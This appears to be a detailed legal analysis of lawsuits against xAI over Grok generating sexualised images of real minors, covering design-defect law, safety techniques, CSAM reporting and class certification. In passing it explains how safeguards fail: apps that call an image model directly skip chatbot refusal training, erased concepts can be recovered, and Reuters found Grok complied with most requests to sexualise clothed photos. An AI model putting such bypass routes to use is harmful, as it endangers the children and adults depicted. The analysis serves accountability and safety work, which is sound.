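California juries can find a design defective in either of two ways.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved this test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. The plaintiffs can argue that ordinary people know, without an expert's help, that a phone app should not turn a yearbook portrait into CSAM. xAI can argue that its customers expected sexual content because it advertised "spicy" pictures, and that a filter's reliability is a technical question.

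The plaintiffs should be able to bring a defect claim even though they were not customers, because California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969).

The risk-benefit test suits the plaintiffs better. The jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks, considering how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost the company, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs show that the design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. xAI would therefore have to justify letting users make sexual images from photographs of real people, which would be hard to do before a jury.

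The Tennessee plaintiffs would probably lose that advantage if the judge applied Tennessee law to their claims. Tennessee courts also consider what consumers expect and what a prudent manufacturer would have done, but the plaintiff generally has the burden of proof.

xAI can also blame the men who made the pictures. The lawyers allege that these men used Grok "as intended", which is an unnecessary risk, since xAI's terms forbid nudifying real people. They need only show that the misuse was foreseeable. Even a crime does not necessarily free the manufacturer. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a teenager had thrown a lump of concrete at a truck, injuring the driver, who blamed the design of the windscreen. A California appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had received the wrong instructions on whether the crime excused the truck's maker.

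The kind of injury could be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs. Product liability mostly covers physical harm, whereas their lawyers describe "emotional and economic injuries". Doe 1's trouble eating and Doe 2's insomnia may help their case, but xAI could argue that strict liability does not cover distress caused by a picture.

### What a developer can do before release

The March complaint lists eleven practices that the plaintiffs' lawyers call industry standard, from filtering training data to removing images after a complaint. They write that xAI "did not use any" of the industry's methods for preventing sexual and abusive content, but six paragraphs later they quote an xAI system prompt that prohibits CSAM. They also acknowledge that Grok was "supposedly" unable to produce full nudity on X. Their later accusation that xAI released Grok without *adequate* safeguards is much easier to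 defend.

A developer can first use a classifier to remove sexual pictures from the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Users cannot easily get a model to draw something it never learned to draw. But no classifier is perfect, and the collections are enormous. If a collection contained ten million sexual pictures and the filter caught 99% of them, the model would still learn from 100,000. Strict filtering also removes some medical pictures and art. xAI has said it trained Aurora, its first image model, on "billions of examples from the internet", but did not say in that announcement what it had removed.

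The developer can then train the model to refuse. People rate its responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers do most of this before release, although the lawyers describe it as happening while the model is working. The training helps with requests that no list of banned words would catch, but it only gives the model a tendency to refuse, so a determined user may still find wording that works. In many systems, a chatbot reads the request and passes instructions to a separate image model. If only the chatbot has learned to refuse, an outside app that sends requests straight to the image model bypasses that training.

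Developers can check whether these measures work before release by red-teaming, which means hiring people to try to defeat the safeguards and then fixing the weaknesses they find. Red-teaming can miss whatever the testers don't think of. Testing for CSAM is also legally risky because US law has no general exception for safety testers, so a tester who succeeded in making CSAM could be committing a crime. Developers can test indirectly, by checking separately whether the model will undress adults in photographs and whether it will alter photographs of clothed children in harmless ways. The plaintiffs allege that xAI failed to test its safety features. They will need xAI's records to prove it, and xAI can't use the law on CSAM to excuse a complete lack of testing.

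### What happens after a user sends a request

A developer can easily and quickly change the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model. The lawyers write that system prompts "override any user prompts", but models do not follow them that reliably, and the instructions in them may conflict. xAI prohibited CSAM while telling Grok to assume good intent. The friend's app may have used its own instructions instead of xAI's.

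A filter can block a request before the model generates an image. Simple filters look for particular words, and better ones use a second model to judge the meaning. For photo editing, the filter has to examine the photograph as well as the text, because the same harmless-sounding words can accompany an adult's selfie or a child's school portrait.

An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the request doesn't matter. Its weakness is in judging age. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, even the best age-estimation software was wrong by about three years on average, so it could easily take a 16-year-old for an adult. A developer can allow for this by blocking sexual pictures of anyone who looks under, say, 25, much as some shops ask young-looking adults for identification.

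A stricter classifier blocks more harmless pictures. Suppose one caught 99% of sexual images of children and wrongly blocked 1% of everything else. Grok posted roughly 4.6 million pictures on X around New Year. If 23,000 of them were sexualised images of children, the classifier would have missed 230 of those and wrongly blocked about 46,000 other pictures. The wrongly blocked users would have been annoyed but could have tried again, while a child can't take back a picture that strangers have copied.

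Hash matching compares files with a database of known CSAM. It can stop a user from uploading a known image and can help clean training data. Some systems recognise a copy even after someone has resized it. The lawyers go too far in suggesting that the method can block "similar, newly generated content". A picture that Grok has just made is not in any database, so hash matching would not have prevented the first image of any plaintiff.

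Watermarking does not stop a model from making an image either. The developer adds a visible label or a hidden signal that identifies the picture as AI-generated. Cropping can remove a label, and hidden signals vary in how well they survive compression. A durable watermark could still have helped the Tennessee plaintiffs by letting viewers know the pictures were fake and perhaps showing which company's model made them.

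### Was there an industry standard?

The lawyers attribute the standard to several organisations, including NIST and Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology to combat child sexual abuse. In April 2024, Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, announced "Safety by Design" commitments from ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not xAI. The companies promised to remove CSAM from training data, stress-test their models, make AI-generated pictures easier to trace and guard their services against abusive requests and results.

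NIST published the final version of its report, AI 100-4, that November. The report covers filtering training data, requests and outputs, along with hash matching, tracking where pictures come from, and testing, so the main technical items on the lawyers' list have good support. But the lawyers are wrong to call the report a "standard", since it surveys techniques and imposes no requirements. Thorn's commitments are also voluntary, and Stability AI, which is now a defendant, signed them.

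Thorn's commitments came out more than a year before Grok Imagine, and the NIST report came out about eight months before it, so xAI can't say the methods were unknown. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's supreme court held that a jury weighing a design's risks and benefits may consider what the rest of the industry does, though following the industry does not prove a design is safe. The same evidence supports the negligence claim more directly, because a jury could ask why xAI left out precautions that its competitors were taking.

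It is less clear how many competitors took such precautions. The March complaint alleges that "all major AI companies" with large image models, apart from xAI, had designed them without the ability to make explicit images. The plaintiffs undermined this claim in July by suing Stability AI for restoring that ability. The lawyers also name Anthropic among the major developers of image generators, although Anthropic, known for its text model Claude, had no comparable image generator.

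The claim is closer to the truth for the largest hosted services. But according to NPR, Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025, and the updates let users strip people down to bikinis. When NPR tried such a request in July 2026, both companies' chatbots refused it. The free version of Grok returned a loading error, which might have been a block or a fault. OpenAI had also announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT, but later postponed the plan. Because the plan did not extend to undressing people in photographs, it shows that a large developer can consider allowing some sexual content without allowing all of it.

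### Can a model make sexual images of adults only?

The plaintiffs' central technical claim is that it is "impossible" to stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from also making them of children. If so, the only safe design would be a model that makes no sexual images.

The claim starts from a true premise, that image models can combine concepts they learned separately. This is how a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen such a picture. In 2023, Maya Okawa and colleagues demonstrated this with small diffusion models trained on simple coloured shapes. They withheld some combinations of shape, colour and size from the training data, and with enough training the models could draw those combinations anyway. A model may combine childhood and nudity in the same way. The companies that signed Thorn's commitments acknowledged this risk.

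Developers could remove images of children, rather than nudity, from the training data. Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues tested this approach in 2025, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. Their detection software missed some of the children in the data. Even when only a small share of the pictures of children remained, users needed just a few more attempts to generate a child wearing glasses. The filtered models also became worse at drawing children in ordinary scenes.

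This solution would be even less useful for the photo-editing product that the plaintiffs blame. The user's photograph already shows the child, so the model only has to add the nudity. For that task, the plaintiffs are right that an ability to undress adults is very hard to separate from an ability to undress teenagers.

Another approach is to remove concepts from a model after it has been trained. In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that it produced much less nudity. Minh Pham and colleagues then recovered supposedly erased concepts from every method they tested, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the concepts rather than removed them. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but less so for Grok Imagine, whose users can't access the model's files.

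None of this research establishes that xAI had to choose between allowing all sexual images and banning them, since a service may block images that its model can make. The plaintiffs' position has also softened. According to CyberScoop, their lawyers say in the July complaint that models able to make explicit images would foreseeably produce CSAM "unless appropriate model-level safeguards were implemented". They wrote this about Stability AI, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier use of the word "impossible".

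The lawyers would do better to drop the stronger claim. Experts could end up arguing over whether perfect separation is possible, even though a product does not have to be perfectly safe to pass either of California's tests. The claim could also help xAI, because if no filter can work while a model makes sexual images of adults, then the missing filters on the lawyers' list did not cause the plaintiffs' injuries.

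The plaintiffs could propose a much simpler alternative. xAI could have blocked Grok from making sexual images from any photograph of a person, whatever the person's age. It would not have needed to determine whether a girl was 17 or 19, or whether she had consented. Adults could still have generated sexual pictures of people who do not exist, with a classifier on the output to catch those who looked young. The rule would mainly have restricted adults who want to make sexual pictures of themselves or a consenting partner, and that loss seems small next to the harm.

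Such a rule could fail if the software did not notice a person in a photograph or did not recognise a picture as sexual. But the plaintiffs' pictures were allegedly made from ordinary photographs, including a yearbook portrait and a graduation picture, where the rule should work best. This looks like the plaintiffs' strongest argument on design, and they can make it without proving anything general about what AI models can learn.

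### The limits that xAI added in 2026

xAI came close to adopting this rule after the uproar in January, though only for part of its service.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Grok's account on X stopped making pictures for people who did not pay | Use X's editing button or Grok's own app and website for free |
| 14 January | X announced a block on putting real people into revealing clothing | Make such pictures in Grok's own app and website and, by some accounts, on X with a verified account |
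| By 19 March | Grok Imagine became available only to subscribers on the app and website | Pay to use it |

The payment requirements were a weak safeguard. A payment card may help police identify a user, and the cost may deter casual users, but neither changes what the model will generate. The block announced on 14 January addressed the actual problem, which was the model's output.

Nine Reuters reporters soon tested Grok's chatbot by giving it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. Chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same or very similar requests, which shows that refusing them was possible. The reporters were all adults, so the tests do not show how Grok treated photographs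 of children, and many of the results would not have counted as nudity.

People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026, five months after X announced the block.

The plaintiffs can make only limited use of these changes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, they cannot use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But if xAI told the jury that a safer design had not been feasible, the plaintiffs could use the January block to show that it was. The rule clearly applies to the Tennessee pictures, which date from 2025. Whether it applies for Does 4 and 5 depends on when the men made the pictures.

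### The other state-law claims

Six other state-law counts remain, apart from the one about reporting to the authorities. Most have a more obvious gap than the design claims.

Count V relies on California's right of publicity, which prohibits knowingly using someone's likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The plaintiffs allege that xAI used their likenesses to sell subscriptions, but they identify no advertisement that showed any of them. They could argue instead that each picture was a product xAI sold, though they would still have to show that the company knowingly used their faces. The minimum award is $750 per person, or only $750,000 for a class of 1,000. Victims can also claim their actual losses and the profits from the use.

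The unfair-competition claim in count VI may fail because, since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The harms the lawyers list are distress, harassment and loss of privacy. Doe 2 sought medical help for her insomnia, and a bill for that might count. The lawyers also want xAI to hand over its revenues, but in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) the state's supreme court limited this kind of recovery to money or property in which the plaintiff had an interest, and the plaintiffs paid xAI nothing.

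In Count IX, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of carelessly performing a safety task it had taken on. It is hard to see what that task was, because they say in the same count that xAI "created Grok to generate sexually explicit content", and elsewhere that it used none of the usual safeguards. They also say they relied on xAI to be careful, but nothing in their account suggests that they had thought about xAI at all before the pictures appeared. They could argue that half-hearted safeguards increased the danger, but they would have to show that they were worse off than if xAI had promised no safeguards.

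Duty is the hardest element of count XI, negligent infliction of emotional distress. California does not recognise a general duty to avoid causing strangers distress, and foreseeable distress alone does not create one. In *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992), the state's supreme court looked for a duty that the defendant had assumed, that the law imposed, or that arose from a relationship with the plaintiff. The plaintiffs had no relationship with xAI. Their best argument is that xAI's own model made the pictures, so xAI did more than fail to protect them from somebody else.

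Count XII, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, requires outrageous conduct, and a jury might well find it outrageous to sell a tool that digitally undresses children. But *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991) also requires that the defendant directed its conduct at the plaintiff or acted in the presence of a plaintiff it was aware of. As far as is known, nobody at xAI had heard of the Tennessee girls when the friend made the pictures. Part of the count also concerns Grok's failure to delete its own posts from X, where none of the five plaintiffs' pictures is known to have appeared.

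Count XIII, public nuisance, is the broadest claim. Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told NPR that AI-generated CSAM is "a scourge on society", and the lawyers cite a 2025 paper by Caoilte Ó Ciardha and colleagues to argue that such material makes abuse seem normal and may lead some people to offend. A private plaintiff must have suffered a different kind of harm from the general public, and someone shown in the pictures plainly has. It is harder to identify the public right that xAI violated. The Restatement that the lawyers quote distinguishes public rights, such as the use of a road, from each person's own right not to be defamed or negligently injured, and a fake sexual image seems to violate a personal right.

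In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), though, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The plaintiffs could compare this with xAI's promotion of spicy pictures, though the comparison would be much closer if xAI had advertised that Grok could undress real people. The other San Jose class action against xAI also includes a nuisance claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Judge Pitts may therefore be the first to decide whether the theory applies to an image generator.

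## What xAI reported to the authorities

Count X accuses xAI of failing to report CSAM as federal law requires. The plaintiffs' best example is Jane Doe 4, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images of her as a child. xAI did file a report, but the plaintiffs say it left out nearly everything the police needed. This claim is difficult to make because the law lets companies omit most of that information.

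### What a company must report

18 U.S.C. § 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires an online service to report apparent CSAM "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC, a private non-profit, has run since 1998. The duty covers morphed images of real children, and xAI, which makes Grok, accepts that the duty applies to it. Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that xAI was "committed to our obligations" under the statute.

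The statute requires the company only to identify itself in its report, name someone NCMEC can contact and describe what it found. The company can choose to include the user's name, email address and location, and the images themselves. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains that reports without basic details "add to the volume that must be analyzed" and do nothing to stop the abuse.

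A company also doesn't have to look for CSAM, though one that never checks will rarely have anything to report. If Congress forced companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police, who generally need a warrant.

A company that files a report must keep the reported material for a year. PolicyRisk puts the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report at $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. A company cannot be fined just because its report is unhelpful.

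### How a report reaches the police

A useful report depends heavily on the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. With one, a case usually goes like this:

1. The company fills in the CyberTipline form, attaches any files and adds what it knows about the account.
2. NCMEC's staff and software check the files and use the IP address to estimate where the user is.
3. NCMEC sends the report to the police for that area. In the United States this is often one of the regional task forces on internet crimes against children.
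4. Investigators serve a subpoena on the internet provider, asking which customer was using that address at that moment. Mobile networks often share one address among many customers, so investigators may also need a port number to tell them apart.
5. With a name and a home address, they ask a judge for a search warrant.

Without an IP address or other location details, NCMEC usually cannot tell which local police force should act on a report, though it still makes the report available to federal agencies. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* classes such a report as "informational" and one that gives the police enough to work with as a "referral". Investigators can ask the company for the missing details, but that takes time, and internet providers keep records of who used which IP address only for a limited time.

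### The report on Jane Doe 4

According to the amended complaint, xAI sent NCMEC only one report about Doe 4, in February 2026, after her stepfather asked Grok for an especially violent image. NPR reports that xAI did not include any of the generated images or the stepfather's IP address. The only picture it sent was the original photograph of Doe 4, asleep on a couch in a panda pyjama shirt.

An analyst who opened that file would have seen a family photograph and nothing illegal. Public accounts do not say whether xAI also sent the wording of the request, which would have shown the analyst why the photograph was in a report about child exploitation.

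Investigators then asked xAI for the IP address several times. CyberScoop reports that they also asked for the thousands of generated images. The plaintiffs allege that xAI did not respond, and Lieff Cabraser says this delayed the investigation for weeks. "They had everything they needed to help law enforcement," Doe 4 said in a statement the firm published. Police eventually found the stepfather, though it is not publicly known how. NCMEC declined to discuss the case with NPR.

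xAI's obligations depend largely on what kind of requests the investigators sent. A company that receives a subpoena or a warrant must comply or challenge it, but the Stored Communications Act limits what an online service may voluntarily give the police in response to an informal email, especially the contents of a user's files. If that law covers Grok, xAI could say it was waiting for the right legal papers. That defence would fit the promise in Fernández's letter to help the police "pursuant to appropriate legal process".

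It would be a weak defence, though, because xAI could at least have replied to say what papers it needed. The same law also lets companies give NCMEC user data in a CyberTipline report, so xAI could have avoided the problem by including the IP address in February.

A single report for 7,000 files is also strange. Either xAI's software missed all but one of the stepfather's requests, or it detected many and the company reported only one, in which case xAI may have broken the law. The records that would show which happened should still exist, because xAI must keep the reported material for a year, until February 2027.

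### Where the 90% figure comes from

Lieff Cabraser also says that, by early 2026, NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports unusable because the company "declined to include user information". The figure is accurate but refers to reports from 2025, which xAI later corrected.

NCMEC described xAI's reports in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 16 March 2026, the day the teenagers sued. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises the letter. xAI submitted over 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90% were "originally deemed inactionable due to limited user information". NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem and eventually raised it with X Corp., which runs the social network X. xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details, including locations.

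Fernández's account is more flattering to xAI. He says that NCMEC gave xAI feedback in late 2025, and that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. NCMEC says it had to appeal to people above the xAI staff it was dealing with, which suggests that the company was less eager. The correction also came late for some victims. Police had no practical way to find the users in more than 90% of the 135,000 reports, or over 121,000, and some of those users may have gone on making or trading images in the meantime.

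The lawyers cite Doe 4's case as an example of this pattern, but xAI filed her report in February 2026, after it had supposedly fixed the problem. Her case is better evidence that the fix was incomplete.

### How other companies compare

Grassley's committee questioned eight companies, which together sent 81% of all the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main problem that NCMEC described |
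|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Many reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Over 80% unusable, among reports on which police gave feedback |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing location or account details in reports of chats |
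| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% initially unusable for lack of user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location information in only 4% |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Child victims not identified in reports of chats |

These percentages measure different things, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the companies. Amazon's figure was zero, but its reports concerned pictures it had found while collecting training data, and there was often no user to identify. After people reviewed them, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

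xAI is more like Grindr, since both had users with accounts and internet connections. Its first reports were also far below the usual standard. Across the whole industry, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened in a little over 10% of reports. And it is clearly possible for an AI company to do better, because OpenAI says its reports may contain information about the user and the child as well as the illegal content itself.

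By August 2026 NCMEC was much more satisfied with xAI. It told Grassley that the company's reports now included names, email addresses, IP addresses and, where there was one, the user's image request. The committee's claim that Grassley's inquiry led to the change is only partly right, because the inquiry began in April, three months after xAI says it finished resubmitting its old reports.

### How many reports involve AI

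In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the number of AI-related reports in 2025 at more than 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts it at more than 400,000, apparently because NCMEC no longer counts Amazon's false alarms. The lower figure is still about six times the 67,000 reports of 2024.

The total covers very different things:

- Over 145,000 reports were about users who used AI tools to engage with or alter a file that was already CSAM.
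- Over 30,000 were about users who uploaded a file with a written request and tried to generate CSAM. This is the closest match to what the plaintiffs describe.
- Over 12,000 were about CSAM in training data.
- Over 7,000 were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.
- Over 3,000 were about other uses, such as sexual chats.
- Over 200,000 did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

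About half the reports can't be classified. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford CIS, blames the CyberTipline's form, which has a single checkbox for generative AI. A company ticks the same box for a newly generated image as for an existing image it found in its training data. Companies also often fail to label AI-generated files. From 2023 to 2025 they marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

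NCMEC does not break the AI total down by company. Even if all 135,000 of xAI's reports counted towards that total, they would make up only about a third of it.

The number of identified victims is much smaller. NCMEC counts just over 275 children directly victimised by AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and says many of the offenders were people in the child's life. The stepfather in Doe 4's case and the friend in Jane Doe 1's fit that description.

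### xAI's figures in its suit against a user

xAI gave its own account of its record in its July 2026 lawsuit in Texas against a Grok user. He is Terry Wayne Harwood, a South Carolina man whose arrest came before the suit, according to the OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that xAI wants damages, a permanent ban on his using Grok and a declaration that he broke its terms of service.

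The complaint, quoted by KEYT, lists 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to NCMEC for 2026 up to that point, and says these led to at least 244 arrests.

That is roughly one arrest for every 300 reports, but this ratio is a poor measure of how useful the reports were. One user can be the subject of many reports, investigations take months, and police have no general duty to tell a company when they arrest someone. Of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025, 77% concerned users outside the United States. If xAI is right that its reports led to the arrests, some of those reports were useful.

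The number of reports is more puzzling, because it conflicts with what xAI told the Senate. Fernández wrote on 22 April that the company had "already submitted over 127,000 in 2026", but the figure in the lawsuit three months later was more than 50,000 lower. The April figure may have included old reports that xAI resubmitted in early January, or the lawsuit's figure may cover only one kind of report. xAI does not seem to have explained the difference, and NCMEC has not yet published its own count for 2026.

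### Can both sides' figures be true?

These figures are mostly compatible. The 90% describes reports from 2025 as xAI first sent them, while the 73,604 reports and 244 arrests are from 2026. xAI could have reported very badly in 2025 and much better in 2026.

xAI's claims are much harder to reconcile with Doe 4's account. Fernández wrote that "every report submitted in 2026" contained the fuller set of data, and that xAI had also added IP addresses. If so, the February report should have included an IP address. Either the plaintiffs are wrong about that report or Fernández was wrong to write "every". In its August letter, NCMEC said only that a majority of xAI's reports include location information, which points towards the second explanation. The February report would settle the matter, and both xAI and NCMEC should have a copy.

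The 135,000 reports from 2025 also make it hard for xAI to deny that it was generally aware of the problem in the year the Tennessee pictures were made.

### Can a victim sue over a missing or useless report?

Section 2258A does not give victims a right to sue. The plaintiffs rely instead on negligence per se, a rule under which a court uses a safety law to decide what counts as careless. In California, a plaintiff must show that:

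- the defendant broke the law;
- this caused the injury;
- the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury; and
- the plaintiff is one of the people it was meant to protect.

California courts treat this as part of an ordinary negligence claim, so a judge might dismiss Count X as a separate count but still let the plaintiffs use the argument elsewhere.

California has let a victim use a reporting law in this way before. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor treated a badly beaten baby and sent her home without telling the authorities, and she was injured again. The state's supreme court let her sue him, partly because of the law on reporting child abuse. But to rely on that law, she had to prove he had actually concluded that someone had beaten her. Courts in many other states have rejected such claims, so it matters whether the judge applies California law to a plaintiff from Wyoming.

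Section 230 should not block Count X, because the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), also known as *Doe 1 v. X Corp.*, let the two boys sue over late reporting to NCMEC. Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* quotes the court's reason, that such claims "do not arise from Twitter's role as a publisher". The boys asked the Supreme Court to revive the claims they had lost, but it refused on 18 May 2026, according to its docket, *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore binds the judge in San Jose. It decided only that Twitter was not immune under Section 230, and the boys still have to prove their case.

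xAI has a more specific protection in § 2258B. It bars most civil claims "arising from the performance of the reporting or preservation responsibilities" of a provider, according to Counsel Stack's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*. xAI can argue that a thin report is still a report, and that the law therefore protects it. There is an exception for intentional misconduct, and here the history of 2025 could help Doe 4. NCMEC had told xAI that its reports lacked the details police needed, so leaving them out again in February looks worse than an ordinary oversight. She could also argue that ignoring the police has nothing to do with reporting to NCMEC.

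But even if xAI has no immunity, she still has to prove a breach. Section 2258A did not require xAI to include an IP address or the generated images, so leaving them out did not violate it. Her claim would be much stronger if xAI knew about other images her stepfather had made and never reported them.

Causation also limits the claim. A company can report an image only after somebody has made it, so a better report could not have prevented the first ones. It might have led to an earlier arrest, so Doe 4 could recover only for what her stepfather made or traded during the delay. Does 1 to 3 have an even weaker claim, because there is no evidence that xAI knew about their images. If the friend reached Grok through another company's app, xAI may have had that company's details but not his.

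## Court, anonymity, class status and the parallel lawsuits

No ruling has been reported on whether the five plaintiffs may represent thousands of other people. Allowing them to do so could multiply what xAI owes, so the company has good reason to fight class status as hard as the accusations.

### From one class to four

In March the lawyers proposed a single nationwide class of people whose childhood images Grok had altered into recognisable "sexualized" pictures. The July complaint, according to Lieff Cabraser, proposes nationwide classes against xAI and Stability AI, each with a Tennessee subclass. The xAI class covers people whose childhood images were used "through xAI's Grok" to make sexually explicit content. The Stability AI class covers those whose images were used "through apps built on Stability AI's models".

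If that summary follows the complaint's wording, "sexually explicit" corrects a fault in the March definition, which was wider than Masha's Law. The new wording creates a smaller problem, because federal law uses almost the same phrase to define CSAM. A judge might have to decide part of a person's case to determine whether she belongs to the class. Courts dislike such "fail-safe" classes because anyone who loses was never a member and so is not bound by the result.

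The plaintiffs probably proposed the Tennessee subclasses in case differences in state law prevent a nationwide class. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit overturned a nationwide class of car buyers who had sued under California law, because other states' laws differed in ways that mattered. xAI can make the same argument about the product-defect claims, since Tennessee and California differ on the burden of proof. With a subclass, the judge can apply Tennessee law to Tennessee residents. The federal claims don't need subclasses, since Masha's Law is the same in every state.

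The subclasses may be too small, though. Tennessee has about 2% of the US population, so a nationwide class of 2,000 would include roughly 40 people there. Courts often treat about 40 members as the minimum for a class.

### Members who do not know they are members

Most members of these classes presumably don't know they belong to them. Even the three Tennessee plaintiffs found out only from an anonymous message or the police. xAI's records may identify the user who uploaded a photograph, but not the child in it. NCMEC counts about 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM across all companies' models, far fewer than the "at least thousands" in the March *Class Action Complaint*.

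This would not necessarily stop the judge from certifying a class. In *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs do not have to show a practical way to identify every class member at that stage.

The problem would recur when the lawyers had to notify people. Members of a class seeking damages have a right to leave it and sue separately. A woman who does not know that a neighbour altered her school photograph cannot make that choice sensibly, yet a settlement would bind her. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court questioned whether any notice could be adequate for people who did not know they had been exposed to asbestos, but it rejected the class on other grounds.

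Paying the class members would also be difficult, because someone would have to compare each claimant's face with files that very few people may lawfully hold. NCMEC or the police could perhaps do this for a few hundred known victims, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for thousands of strangers.

xAI could also argue that people who have never heard of their pictures have not been harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for those whose reports had gone to another business, and not for the 6,332 whose files had stayed with the agency. This should be a manageable problem for the plaintiffs, because Grok sends every picture to at least one other person, the user who asked for it. The Sixth Circuit also rejected a similar argument in *Doe v. Boland*.

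The Pornhub litigation gives the plaintiffs a useful precedent. In 2023 a federal judge in California certified a class of people who had appeared as minors in videos or images on the company's sites, though many of them cannot have known they were there. But those files were on public websites, and most of the pictures at issue here went privately to the person who requested them.

### Common questions and individual ones

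The lawyers list ten questions common to the class, which they say outweigh the questions specific to individual members. The clearest common question is whether xAI could have added more safeguards. The design claims are the best suited to a class action because xAI chose Grok's filters for all its users at once.

Other questions need separate answers:

- Is the picture sexually explicit?
- Is the person in it recognisable, and was she a minor in the original photograph?
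- Did Grok make it, or another model?
- When was it made? xAI knew more in February 2026 than in August 2025, and its filters had changed.

Whether counts I to III can go ahead as a class action may depend on what xAI had to know to be liable. If a general awareness that Grok would make some CSAM is enough for the federal crimes, one trial could settle the question of knowledge for everybody. If the company had to know about each particular picture, as precedent suggests, the jury would have to decide that question thousands of times.

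The flat $150,000 in damages under Masha's Law both helps and hurts the case for a class action. The court would not have to calculate each person's loss, although each would still have to show a personal injury. But class actions are most useful when claims are too small to bring alone, and $150,000 plus legal fees is enough to make a separate lawsuit worthwhile. Masha's Law has also had no filing deadline since 2022. The plaintiffs' best answer is that people can't file their own lawsuits over pictures they don't know exist.

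One of the lawyers' two fallbacks is a class limited to particular issues, which the Ninth Circuit permitted in principle in *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace* (1996). A single jury might decide whether Grok's design was defective, and each victim would then prove the rest of her own case. This looks like the most realistic way to handle thousands of very different pictures.

The other is a class that seeks only an injunction. It would not require individual notice, so the difficulty of finding members would matter much less. But the named plaintiffs would have to show that they are at risk of future harm. That could be difficult because police have arrested two of the three men, the third is dead, and xAI has changed its filters. The plaintiffs could reply that anyone with a photograph of them could do the same.

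### Which plaintiffs can represent which class

Under *La Mar v. H & B Novelty* (1973), a Ninth Circuit case, people who have no claim against a company generally cannot represent those who do. This makes it very important for the class that the lawyers added Stability AI in July as a source of the Tennessee pictures. The table assumes that one app made all the Tennessee pictures.

| Model behind the friend's app | xAI, nationwide | xAI, Tennessee | Stability AI, nationwide | Stability AI, Tennessee |
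|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok only | Does 1–5 | Does 1–3 | Nobody | Nobody |
| A Stability AI model only | Does 4 and 5 | Nobody | Does 1–3 | Does 1–3 |
| Both | Does 4 and 5, and any of Does 1–3 whose picture Grok made | Any of Does 1–3 whose picture Grok made | Any of Does 1–3 whose picture Stability AI's model made | Same as nationwide |
| Neither | Does 4 and 5 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Only the nationwide class against xAI has a representative in every case. The class case against Stability AI depends entirely on an app that nobody has publicly named.

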